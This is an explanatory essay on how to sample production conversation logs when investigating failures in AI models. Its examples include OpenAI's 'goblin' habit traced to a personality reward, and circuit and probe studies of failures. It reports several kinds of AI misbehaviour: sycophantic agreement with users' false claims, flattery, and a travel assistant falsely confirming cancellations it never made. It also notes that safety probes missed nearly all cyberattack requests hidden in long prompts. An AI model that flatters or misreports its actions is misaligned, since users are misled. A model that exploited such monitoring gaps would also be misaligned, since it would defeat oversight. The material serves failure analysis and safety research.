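The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

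With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI looked at where in its traffic they appeared. Many came from users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it:

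$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78.$$

OpenAI suspected that training for the Nerdy personality was responsible. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training favours those with a high reward. With help from Codex, OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word.

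This didn't explain the one-third of creature mentions that came from outside the Nerdy personality, so OpenAI tracked mention rates during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt, but mentions without it rose by nearly the same proportion, so the habit seemed to have spread beyond it. Reusing the model's own answers as training examples could reinforce the habit, and OpenAI found many creature words in the training data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose again compared with GPT-5.4.

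A team that sampled only conversations with the Nerdy personality could have found the faulty reward, but it would have had little reason to look for mentions of goblins in the training data of a model without that personality.

### What 1,000 responses would contain

OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates, so suppose that 7.8% of Nerdy responses and 0.1% of other responses mention a goblin. These invented figures match the 78-fold difference and Nerdy's two-thirds share of mentions. Suppose also that investigators can check only 1,000 responses.

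Simple random sampling would give them about 25 Nerdy responses, with some variation from draw to draw. *Proportional allocation* fixes the number at 25, to match Nerdy's share of traffic, and equal allocation takes 500 from each group. *Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, gives more draws to strata that are large or internally varied:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_hS_h}{\sum_g N_gS_g}.$$

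$n$ is the total number of draws, $N_h$ is the size of stratum $h$, and $S_h$ is the standard deviation within it. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate $p_h$, $S_h$ is $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, which is 0.268 for Nerdy and 0.032 for everyone else. Nerdy responses vary more, but they get only 18% of the draws because there are so few of them.

| Design | Responses from Nerdy | Responses from everyone else | Expected goblins from Nerdy | Expected goblins from everyone else | Variance of the prevalence estimate, relative to Neyman |
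|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 25 | about 975 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.07 |
| Proportional | 25 | 975 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.97 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 39 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Neyman | 179 | 821 | 14 | 0.8 | 1.00 |

The last column is a measure of how well each design estimates the overall share of responses with goblins. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) gives the formula for comparing any stratified design with the best one:

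$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{\mathrm{Var}(a^\star)}=\sum_h\frac{(a_h^\star)^2}{a_h},$$

where $a_h$ is the share of draws that stratum $h$ receives and $a_h^\star$ is its share under Neyman allocation. Equal allocation would need 41% more draws for the same precision, and proportional allocation would need almost twice as many. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) gives the textbook result that proportional allocation has a smaller variance than simple random sampling, as long as the sample is a small part of the population. With rare failures the gain can be slight, and here it is only 5%.

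All four designs are poor for finding out why goblins appear outside Nerdy. Neyman allocation has a 44% chance of finding none there, and equal allocation 61%. A stratum with a low failure rate adds little uncertainty to a prevalence estimate for its size, so Neyman allocation assigns it few draws. An investigator looking for mechanisms may need to search that stratum harder because its failures are scarce.

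Neyman allocation would also have been a poor choice for the travel developer. It would have assigned about 7% of the 300,000 automated checks to partner conversations and found about seven missing-tool failures, while the developer's even split found 50.

### When the failure rates are unknown

To use Neyman's formula, investigators need to know how much each stratum varies, which for a new failure means knowing roughly how often it happens there. They could estimate this from a small pilot sample, but the estimate can be badly wrong. If they read 100 responses from outside Nerdy, there is a 90% chance that none mentions a goblin. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula assigns no more draws to that stratum, which makes up 97.5% of the traffic.

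Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, tested rules that use pilot estimates in this way and found that sparse pilots could make their errors more than ten times as large. Their own method chooses one observation at a time. One more draw from a stratum that already has $n_h$ observations reduces the variance in proportion to

$$\frac{N_h^2S_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)}.$$

Because each stratum's standard deviation $S_h$ is unknown, the method draws a plausible value at random from a distribution that reflects how much data it has on that stratum. It then samples from the stratum with the largest expected reduction. A stratum with few observations has a wide distribution, so it occasionally gets a high value and another chance to be sampled. In a test on CivilComments, a public collection of online comments, the method's error was within about 8% of the error achievable with the true standard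 deviations, and 7–14% lower than with equal allocation.

That is a fairly small advantage over a design that needs no pilot. A rough allocation often works well because precision changes slowly near the optimum. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* proves this for compromises between proportional and Neyman allocation. In the goblin example, an allocation halfway between the two gives Nerdy about 10% of the draws instead of 18%, and the variance is 6% above the minimum.

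Morikawa and colleagues also adapt the formula for strata whose observations take different amounts of effort to collect, making $n_h$ proportional to $N_hS_h/\sqrt{c_h}$, where $c_h$ is the effort per observation. If a partner conversation took four times as much work to rebuild and check as a chat-app one, its allocation relative to the chat app would halve. This suits a prevalence estimate, but it reduces sampling of the conversations that are hardest to replay, and a failure mechanism may occur only in those.

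### Equal numbers of failures

To find mechanisms, investigators should usually draw equal numbers of failures from each stratum, even though this may mean checking very unequal numbers of conversations. At the invented rates, they would have to check about 640 Nerdy responses to find 50 that mention a goblin, and about 50,000 other responses to find another 50. If a word defines the failure, a text search makes this easy. In a million responses, the search would find about 1,950 Nerdy responses that mention a goblin and 975 others, and investigators could choose 50 from each group at random.

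Drawing equal numbers from each group helps more when failures are spread less evenly. A random sample of 100 goblin responses would already include about 33 from outside Nerdy, so an equal draw would add only about 17 more. In the travel developer's sampling frame, 20 random failures would include about two missing-tool cases, while an equal draw would include ten. The equal draw would raise the average attribution score of a connection used only in missing-tool failures from 0.1 to 0.5, making that connection much more likely to pass the cutoff.

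Sampling equal numbers can't correct a search that is too narrow. OpenAI eventually found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit as goblins, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A sample of "goblin" responses would miss a response that mentioned only a raccoon, however carefully investigators divided the sample between personalities.

### Score-weighted draws

Most failures have no telltale word, but a model can often estimate which items are suspicious. Pinterest uses such scores to measure how many views go to images and videos that break its rules. The system, which Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe, has run daily for more than a year. It gives each item $j$ the weight

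$$w_j=C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma}+\epsilon),$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views, $s_j$ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly each affects selection. The small constant $\epsilon$ is a floor that gives every item in the frame some chance of selection. An item without a score gets a substitute, such as the day's median, so that new content isn't left out. In production, Pinterest sets $\nu$ and $\gamma$ to 1.

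The chance of choosing item $j$ on a given draw is $p_j=w_j/\sum_k w_k$. A language model then labels each sampled item as violating ($Y=1$) or not ($Y=0$). Pinterest estimates prevalence with a Hansen–Hurwitz ratio, which uses inverse-probability weighting for draws that can select the same item more than once:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i C_iY_i/p_i}{\sum_i C_i/p_i}.$$

The sums include only the sampled items. A high risk score makes an item more likely to be sampled but doesn't affect its label. Using the scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone.

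Across policies, the resulting prevalence estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues don't give the correlation, but they mention that some users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it. The weak correlation is further evidence that complaint counts are a poor guide to how often something happens.

Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating, and drew 10,000 at a time. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower. At $\gamma=4$, violating items made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma=1$, because a few low-scoring items had such large weights that the 10,000 draws gave only about as much precision as 100 equally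 weighted ones.

A sample with 20% violations provides many failures to trace, but nearly all of them may be violations that the scoring model already recognises. In another simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the scores less accurate, as might happen when content changes. The prevalence estimates remained unbiased, though the interval became up to 63% wider. Unbiased estimates don't guarantee a useful prompt set, because any one sample may still contain no examples of a new kind of failure with low scores.

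The floor therefore matters more for diagnosis than for measurement. Suppose a log has a million conversations, each counting once. A filter scores 10,000 of them at 0.9 and the rest at practically zero, and investigators draw 1,000 with $\gamma=1$. They would expect to draw only 0.1 low-scoring conversations with a floor of 0.000001, the value in Pinterest's simulations, but 99 with a floor of 0.001. Any conversation can be drawn with either floor, but only the larger one gives investigators a realistic chance to see what the filter misses.

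### Looking for signs of trouble in agent sessions

Developers can also select agent sessions with simple rules, without having a model read the sessions. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) tests rules for detecting when users rephrase requests, ask for a human or say thanks, and for detecting near-identical replies, failed tool calls and repeated calls. The paper applies these rules to recorded runs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an agent for help with airline bookings or retail orders.

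They took 100 runs at random, 100 with at least ten user messages, and 100 that the rules ranked highly. Three experts, who didn't know how each run had been selected, judged whether it contained enough evidence to suggest a specific improvement to the agent. These are the shares that at least two experts considered informative:

| Selection method | All runs | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
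| Random | 54% | 76% | 41% |
| At least ten user messages | 74% | 84% | 50% |
| Rules | 82% | 96% | 67% |

Part of the difference comes from how many failures each method selected. There were 70 failed runs among the long conversations, 52 among the runs selected by the rules and 37 in the random sample. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the results to match the random sample's mix of failures and successes, the informative share was 63% for long conversations and 78% for the rules. Without that adjustment, the gap between those two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The experts' standards also varied, with the strictest calling 57% of runs informative and the most lenient 74%.

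Chen and colleagues conclude that the rules don't favour any type of issue. They base this on the informative runs, where tool-use problems made up 57–60% for all three methods and conversation problems made up most or all of the rest. These categories are too broad to show whether the rules favour particular mechanisms. For example, copying and missing-tool failures would both count as tool-use problems.

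The rules also miss sessions that run smoothly but end with a wrong answer, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. When the travel assistant falsely confirms a cancellation, it never makes a tool call, so no call fails. A user who believes the confirmation may say thanks, and the rules could then select the conversation as an example of good service.

### Clustering before the draw

Investigators who don't know what to look for can cluster similar conversations and draw from every cluster. This makes small clusters easier to find. If they draw ten conversations from each of 50 clusters, a cluster of 200 conversations contributes as many as one of 200,000. Each conversation's chance of being drawn is 5% in the small cluster and 0.005% in the large one, so they need to record the cluster sizes.

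The groups depend on what the clustering software compares. *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) names this as the method's main limitation. Comparing sequences of tool calls wouldn't separate the two kinds of false cancellation, since both end without a call. Comparing the text of the system prompts probably would, because many partners' prompts contain the instruction to confirm every request.

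*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) clusters 126 coding agents, each a combination of language model and agent software, into five types using behavioural measures such as run length. It represents each agent by its median across hundreds of runs, which gives a stable picture of typical behaviour but leaves out anything that happens in one run out of a hundred. An investigator looking for rare failures would have to cluster individual sessions.

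*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) converts the runs themselves into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for similar runs, and uses these to pick a small set of benchmark tasks that represents the agents' range of behaviour. This should work well for detecting broad changes in an agent. But a rare failure may look much like an ordinary run, in which case a representative subset may leave it out.

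Husain and Shankar describe a more flexible approach, in which a person labels examples from each cluster and a coding agent uses the labels to look for similar cases or different failures. They advise starting with broad exploration and relying more on targeted signals as the team learns what matters, but keeping some random conversations in every batch. Without those random conversations, investigators who follow each round of labels may keep returning to failures they already understand.

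### Successful conversations as comparisons

As with the Colosseum prompts, the comparison prompt determines what patching can find. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says this prompt "essentially defines the task".

One option is to compare failures with real successes. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, did this to study why a model uses a word it has been told to avoid, such as answering "Paris" to a question about the capital of France. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct paid more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. An investigator who saw only the failures could easily have taken this pattern for the cause, because it fits the popular explanation that naming a word draws the model's attention to it.

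The successes also have to be similar to the failures in other ways. Without the instruction, the model gave the forbidden word an average probability of 0.80 on prompts where it later failed and 0.39 on prompts where it succeeded. Rana therefore sorted the prompts into five bins by this probability and compared failures with successes in the same bin. In the top bin, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.90 in successes but only 0.19 in failures. Rana notes that some of this gap is inevitable, because the model can't fail unless the word stays fairly likely.

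In the bottom bin, the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.41, so naming the word may matter for some failures. This bin had only 62 failures, compared with 438 in the top one, so a random sample of failures would contain few of them. Sampling equal numbers from each bin would give investigators a better chance of finding a separate mechanism, if there is one.

Matching also hides the effect of the matched variable. Within a bin, failures and successes have similar starting probabilities, so comparing them can't reveal that a high starting probability makes failure more likely. Rana found this relationship by comparing different bins, where the share of answers containing the forbidden word rose from 5% in the lowest bin to 44% in the highest.

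### Edited prompts

Investigators can instead edit a failing prompt until the failure disappears. This controls the differences more tightly than finding a similar conversation, but it hides whatever the edit leaves unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of changing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses those that detect a political leader or determine that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing on both prompts.

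For the sentence about Mary, John and the gift, Heimersheim and Nanda list several edits that test different things. Replacing the names while keeping the grammar traces where the model stores them. Swapping the order in which the names first appear also traces the names, but keeps the same giver and recipient. Replacing the repeated name with a third one tests the parts of the model that depend on a name appearing twice.

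They recommend small edits to explore what individual components do, and a wide range of prompts to confirm a complete circuit. Fewer features stay constant across a wider range, so fewer parts of the circuit can go unnoticed. Small edits are hard to make in real conversations. Removing the earlier cancellation from a travel conversation also shortens it and changes how many times the user has asked for help, and any of these differences could affect the result.

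### Two answers to the same prompt

A model's replies vary from run to run, so the same prompt can produce both a failure and an acceptable answer. OpenAI used this in the goblin audit by comparing the rewards for answers to the same task with and without goblins. The task was identical, so its difficulty or subject couldn't explain the difference in reward. But the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways that the reward favoured. The Nerdy reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, so comparing its scores couldn't show how the habit spread to answers without that prompt. OpenAI needed the separate comparison of mention rates to discover that spread.

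Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the same design to a model's internal features when they compared its bad and acceptable replies. For an answer $C$, the attribution score of feature $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt is

$$\delta_{i,t}(C)=-\big(g_t(C)\cdot d_i\big)\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

Here $a_t$ is the model's activations at that token, $\bar a$ is their average over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the direction that represents the feature. The gradient $g_t(C)$ measures how quickly answer $C$ becomes less likely as the activations change. The score is high if the feature is more active than usual and makes $C$ more likely.

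Both answers follow the same prompt, so $a_t$ is the same for both. Subtracting the score for the acceptable answer $C'$ gives

$$\delta_{i,t}(C)-\delta_{i,t}(C')=\big((g_t(C')-g_t(C))\cdot d_i\big)\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

A feature in the prompt can therefore score highly if it favours the bad answer, even though it is equally active before both answers. If it supports both equally, its contributions cancel. For example, when a user asks for reassurance about a bad business plan, a feature that detects the request might contribute 0.4 to a flattering answer and 0.4 to a kind but honest one. The difference is zero, although the model might not have written either answer without that feature.

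Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared this attribution method with ranking features by how much their activity differed between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. In its top 100, attribution found more features that changed the behaviour when strengthened or weakened. The provocative-content feature described earlier had the largest effect. Strengthening it in a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% in one case study and undesirable agreement by 40% in the other.

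The design leaves out prompts on which the model nearly always fails. If a prompt fails with probability $q$ and investigators sample $k$ answers, the chance of getting at least one failure and one success is

$$1-q^k-(1-q)^k.$$

The chance that ten answers to the same prompt include at least one failure and one success is 99.8% if the prompt fails half the time, but less than 10% if it fails 99% of the time. If the missing-tool failure happens almost every time a partner's prompt contains the order to confirm, repeated sampling will rarely produce both a failed and a successful answer. Investigators would then need an edited prompt or a successful conversation for comparison.

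For a copying failure in the travel assistant, the three kinds of comparison would have different blind spots:

| Comparison | Question it helps answer | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Another user's second cancellation, which succeeded | Why do only some second cancellations fail? | The role of the earlier confirmation, which both conversations contain |
| The same conversation without the earlier cancellation | Does the earlier confirmation matter? | Causes in the rest of the conversation, such as the system prompt |
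| A correct answer to the same prompt | What makes the model favour the false claim? | Anything that supports both answers equally |

### A procedure for drawing the set

With the travel developer's frame of six million conversations and its budget of 300,000 automated checks, investigators could proceed as follows. For the numbers, we again assume that the judge makes no mistakes. In practice, someone would have to read the flagged conversations to remove false positives.

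1. Write down which traffic the frame excludes and which dates it covers. Choose strata from fields that the log already contains, in this case the chat app and partner apps. Keep each conversation's system prompt and a coded user identifier so that it is possible to regroup the failures later.

2. Draw a random core of 60,000 conversations from the whole frame, which gives each one a 1% chance of selection. Check them all, whether or not a user or filter flagged them. The core should contain about nine copying failures and one missing-tool failure.

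3. Use the other 240,000 checks for targeted draws, with 120,000 from each stratum. These give a chat-app conversation a 2.1% chance of selection and a partner conversation a 40% chance. If risk scores guide the draws, set the floor high enough for low-scoring conversations to appear, and save the scores and weights.

4. Calculate each conversation's chance of entering through at least one route. If the core and targeted draws are independent, this is
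$$\pi=1-(1-\pi_{\text{core}})(1-\pi_{\text{target}}),$$
or 3.1% for chat-app conversations and 40.6% for partner ones. The checks should find about 28 copying failures and 41 missing-tool failures.

5. Choose 20 failures at random from each stratum, and multiply $\pi$ by the chance of surviving this step. The final inclusion probabilities are about 2.2% for copying failures and 20% for missing-tool failures. In a prevalence estimate, each copying failure counts as 45 and each missing-tool failure as five. Keep the unused failures for later tests.

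6. Add striking cases and user reports as a separate group, and mark their inclusion probabilities as unknown. They may reveal a mechanism that the other draws missed, but they don't belong in the prevalence estimate.

7. Prepare at least two kinds of comparison for each failure, and note what the failing and comparison prompts have in common. Where possible, sample several answers to the failing prompt and record how often it fails.

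8. Record every prompt that drops out during replay or tracing, along with its stratum and the reason. If 15 of the 20 partner conversations can't be replayed, draw replacements from the unused failures and find out what the 15 had in common.

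## How can investigators tell whether a finding depends on the sample?

The travel investigators now have 20 failures from the chat app and 20 from partner apps, with 8 and 21 more in reserve. Suppose they trace the 40 failures and find a circuit. Another random draw would have given them different failures, and perhaps a different circuit. They can start to check whether the circuit depends on the draw by reanalysing the prompts they already have, which takes only computing time. They would learn more by testing the circuit on new conversations, but that takes longer.

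### Splitting the sample in half

The easiest check is to randomly split the failures in half, run the whole discovery procedure on each half, and test each half's circuit on the other half's prompts. Investigators should repeat this with many splits. They should keep each user's failures in the same half, because near-copies of a conversation in both halves would inflate the agreement between the results.

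The halves also show how noisy each attribution score is. If a connection's score has standard deviation $\sigma$ across $n$ independent failures, the difference between its two half-averages has standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n/2}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

which is twice the standard error of the average over the full set. If a connection's half-averages typically differ by 0.2, its overall average has a standard error of about 0.1, and it may have passed the cutoff by luck.

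Circuits from the two halves will probably share fewer connections than investigators would like. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. In their experiments, the average was 0.56 when they resampled prompts with replacement and 0.79 across newly generated datasets. Circuits with little overlap can do the same job, so a circuit's faithfulness on the other half is more informative than overlap. It also gives later transfer tests a noise level that includes the variation from rediscovering the circuit.

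If each half's circuit works almost as well on the other half's prompts as on its own, the sample is large enough to give a repeatable result. If the circuits do much worse on the other half, there may be too few prompts, or a rare mechanism may have landed mostly in one half. A less noisy scoring method can help. EAP-IG averages the gradient between the two prompts. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step, and their circuits overlapped across fresh subsamples at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

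Agreement between halves of the sample doesn't show whether a finding holds for conversations unlike those in it. A set built from just one of Wu and colleagues' sentence templates would probably pass this check and still miss the circuits behind the others. The 16 copying failures from the first travel investigation would probably have passed too. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that a probe's good score on the kind of data used to train it can't show whether it has learned the behaviour or only something that accompanies the behaviour in that data.

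### Leaving out one source

To see whether a finding depends on one part of the sample, investigators can remove a stratum or a source of flags, repeat the analysis, and test the result on the part they removed. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with probes that detect malicious prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. It measured AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing, and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out in turn. Across four models, AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

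One likely reason is that many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. An incident prompt set has the same weakness if all the failures come from user reports and all the comparison conversations come from random traffic.

Fomin also measured how much each feature's weight in the classifier depended on a single dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ with all the data and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, its *retention* is

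$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention near 1 means that no single dataset matters much. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% had a retention below 0.5 on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The cutoff is arbitrary, and a cutoff of 0.3 would change the Llama figure to 14%, while 0.7 would change it to 56%. Removing the low-retention features hardly changed performance on held-out datasets, so Fomin doesn't claim that they caused the drop.

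Investigators could calculate the same ratio for attribution scores, but a connection with low retention may still be a real cause of failures in one stratum. Fomin, by contrast, treats low-retention features as shortcuts. In the travel investigation, a connection used only in missing-tool failures has an average score of 0.5 over the 40 prompts and zero without the partner conversations. Its retention is therefore zero, even though it is part of the real cause of the partner failures. To tell such a cause from an artifact of how the conversations were collected, investigators have to patch the connection and see whether the failure changes.

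If a circuit still appears after a stratum is removed from the sample, the remaining conversations probably cover the mechanism used in that stratum. How often this happens depends on the behaviour. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on samples from existing datasets with one kind of conversation left out, then tested them on that kind. Probes for high-stakes situations kept 95% of the improvement from the full training set, compared with 76% for probes for harmful replies and 51% for probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction.

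Leaving out a source can test a finding's dependence only on sources already in the sample. Fomin adds that this check is too lenient when the sources resemble each other, as two keyword filters might.

### A table of transfer tests

Investigators can learn more by finding a separate circuit for each stratum and testing every circuit on every stratum. Suppose a shop's assistant sometimes gives customers the wrong order number in web chat, in its phone app and by email. The investigators measure these faithfulness scores:

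| Circuit found on | Tested on web chat | Tested on phone app | Tested on email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Phone app | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Email | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Investigators should compare scores within a column, because those use the same test prompts. Suppose the random halves showed that a shortfall of up to 0.10 could be noise. The web-chat circuit falls short by 0.09 on phone-app failures, and the phone-app circuit by 0.02 on web-chat failures. Both shortfalls are within that range, so each circuit can replace the other, which suggests one shared mechanism. The web-chat and email circuits are almost useless on each other's failures, so those two strata appear to have distinct mechanisms. The phone-app circuit works on email failures, but the email circuit doesn't work on phone-app failures, so the phone-app circuit covers the email mechanism and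 something more.

These three readings aren't quite consistent. If web chat and the phone app used exactly the same mechanism, email should relate to both in the same way. One explanation is that nine in ten phone-app failures use the web-chat mechanism and the rest use the email one. The web-chat circuit would then score about 0.81 on the phone app, since $0.9\times0.90+0.1\times0.03\approx0.81$, and the gap would be small enough to be mistaken for noise. Investigators could check this by testing the web-chat circuit on each phone-app failure separately. If the explanation is right, the circuit should explain most of them well and a few hardly at all.

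Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, made a similar table with probes. They studied models that gave in when a user pushed back, either by accepting a false claim or by endorsing an opinion after first staying neutral. These are the AUC scores:

| Model and test set | Probe trained on false claims | Probe trained on opinions | Probe trained on both |
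|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, false claims | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama, false claims | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, each probe works fairly well on the other kind of sycophancy. In Llama, each probe does much worse on the other kind, but the combined probe scores 0.92 on both test sets, so someone who had trained only that probe would have seen no sign of a difference. The same complaint can therefore have one internal representation in one model and two in another.

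A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so Baez and colleagues also tried to change the behaviour. They calculated the average difference in activations between sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, then added it to each model's activations. In Llama, the difference calculated from opinions changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the one from false claims changed it by 19. In Gemma, the two worked about equally well. Baez and colleagues caution that their datasets may differ subtly despite their controls.

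The layer under study can also affect the answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared how Qwen3-30B-Instruct represents agreement with a user's false claims and agreement with true ones. The directions for the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in early layers (where 1 means the same direction), but only about 0.07 by layer 25. An investigator who looked only at the early layers would have concluded that the model doesn't distinguish them.

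### Estimating what the sample hasn't shown

Once investigators have sorted random failures by mechanism, they can estimate how many failures belong to groups they haven't seen. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on German ciphers. If $N_1$ is the number of groups with exactly one member among $n$ failures, the estimated share in unseen groups is

$$\hat M=\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

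With 60 failures and three groups of one, the estimated chance that the next failure will belong to a new group is 3/60, or 5%. Any of the 60 failures could have been the last one drawn, and in three of those 60 cases, that failure would have belonged to a group missing from the other 59.

If group $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of failures, the estimate and the true unseen share have these averages:

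$$E[\hat M]=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1},\qquad E[M]=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n.$$

The estimate is slightly too high on average, by less than one percentage point for 60 failures, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that this bias falls in proportion to $1/n$. Chance can cause a larger error, because a count of three is compatible with expected counts from about 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the unseen share between 1% and 15%. When the unseen share is very small, more data doesn't always solve this problem. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can keep the error small relative to the true share for every possible distribution of group sizes.

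The estimate is for the combined share of all unseen mechanisms, so an estimate of 5% could mean one mechanism or 50. The rule of three instead puts an upper limit on the share of any single unseen mechanism.

None of this works for hand-picked failures, because they weren't equally likely to be drawn. All 16 failures that recurred on replay in the first travel investigation came from copying. With no groups of one, the formula would have put the unseen share at zero, although the missing tool caused 40% of failures. If an investigator deliberately kept one example of every odd case, every group would have one member and the estimate would be 100%. For randomly chosen user reports, the formula estimates the chance that the next report will show something new, which may be very different from the chance that the next failure will.

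Stratified samples need a separate estimate for each stratum. If one of the 20 chat-app failures and four of the 20 partner failures each formed a group of one, the estimates would be 5% and 20%. Chat-app failures make up 90% of the failures in the frame, so the weighted estimate is $0.9\times5\%+0.1\times20\%=6.5\%$. Pooling the 40 failures would give 12.5%. The weighted estimate may still be somewhat high, since a mechanism unseen in one stratum may have appeared in the other. Repeated failures from one user make the estimate too low, because a mechanism that has affected only that user no longer forms a group of one.

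The estimate of how much remains unseen also depends on how investigators group failures. If they group by symptom, every false cancellation falls into one group and the estimate is zero. If they separate any two failures whose circuits differ, nearly every failure may be in its own group and the estimate approaches 100%. A clustering program that avoids very small clusters will always give a low estimate. It is more defensible to group two failures together when one circuit explains both, provided investigators set this rule before they count.

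### Testing on fresh logs

New conversations are a harder test, because nobody chose them or adjusted the analysis to fit them. Investigators should first check whether the mechanism predicts which conversations will fail. In the travel developer's frame, the assistant failed in 900 of the 90,000 chat-app conversations with a second cancellation. Suppose that in a similar month of new logs, the copying heads are strongly active in 1,800 such conversations, 810 of which fail. The failure rate is then 45% in those conversations and about 0.1% in the other 88,200. If the heads were equally active in successes and failures, they might still be necessary for the false claim, but they couldn't explain why only some conversations fail.

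The next step is to disable the mechanism in new failures from every stratum. Here are two possible results with 30 failures from each:

| | Chat-app failures removed | Partner failures removed | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 27 | 0 | 45% |
| Second result | 14 | 13 | 45% |

The two results have the same total but need different follow-up. In the first, the investigators have explained nearly all the chat-app failures but none of the partner-app failures, so they need to look for another mechanism in partner apps. In the second, the mechanism contributes to failures in both kinds of app, but something else does too, perhaps a second mechanism or backup components that take over when the first ones stop working.

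If the prompts fail on only 80% of reruns, about six of every 30 failures would disappear by chance, without any intervention. Investigators should therefore rerun the same prompts with the model unchanged. They should also rerun them with a similar number of randomly chosen components disabled, to check that the intervention didn't just damage the model.

Investigators also need to test every behaviour that users would describe in the same way. Vennemeyer and colleagues could change how often a model agreed with false claims with little effect on how often it praised the user. A developer who tested a fix for flattery only on false claims might therefore think the problem was solved while the praise continued. The test should also include strata where the suspected cause is absent, because OpenAI's references to goblins returned in a model that never had the Nerdy personality.

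A failed test is harder to interpret if the developer has updated the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that retraining probes after an update recovered a median of 98% of the performance they had lost. The updated model evidently still contained the information, although the old probe could no longer detect it well. Investigators should therefore repeat the discovery procedure on the new model before concluding that a mechanism is gone.

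### How probes have fared on production traffic

Most published tests on production data are of probes, which detect a property of a conversation but don't explain a failure. These tests still show how much a result can change between the prompts used to find it and the traffic a company applies it to.

Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks is the most detailed example. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on attacks hidden in very long ones, made by surrounding a request with code from several repositories. These are the shares of attacks the probes missed:

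| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Averages a score over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% |
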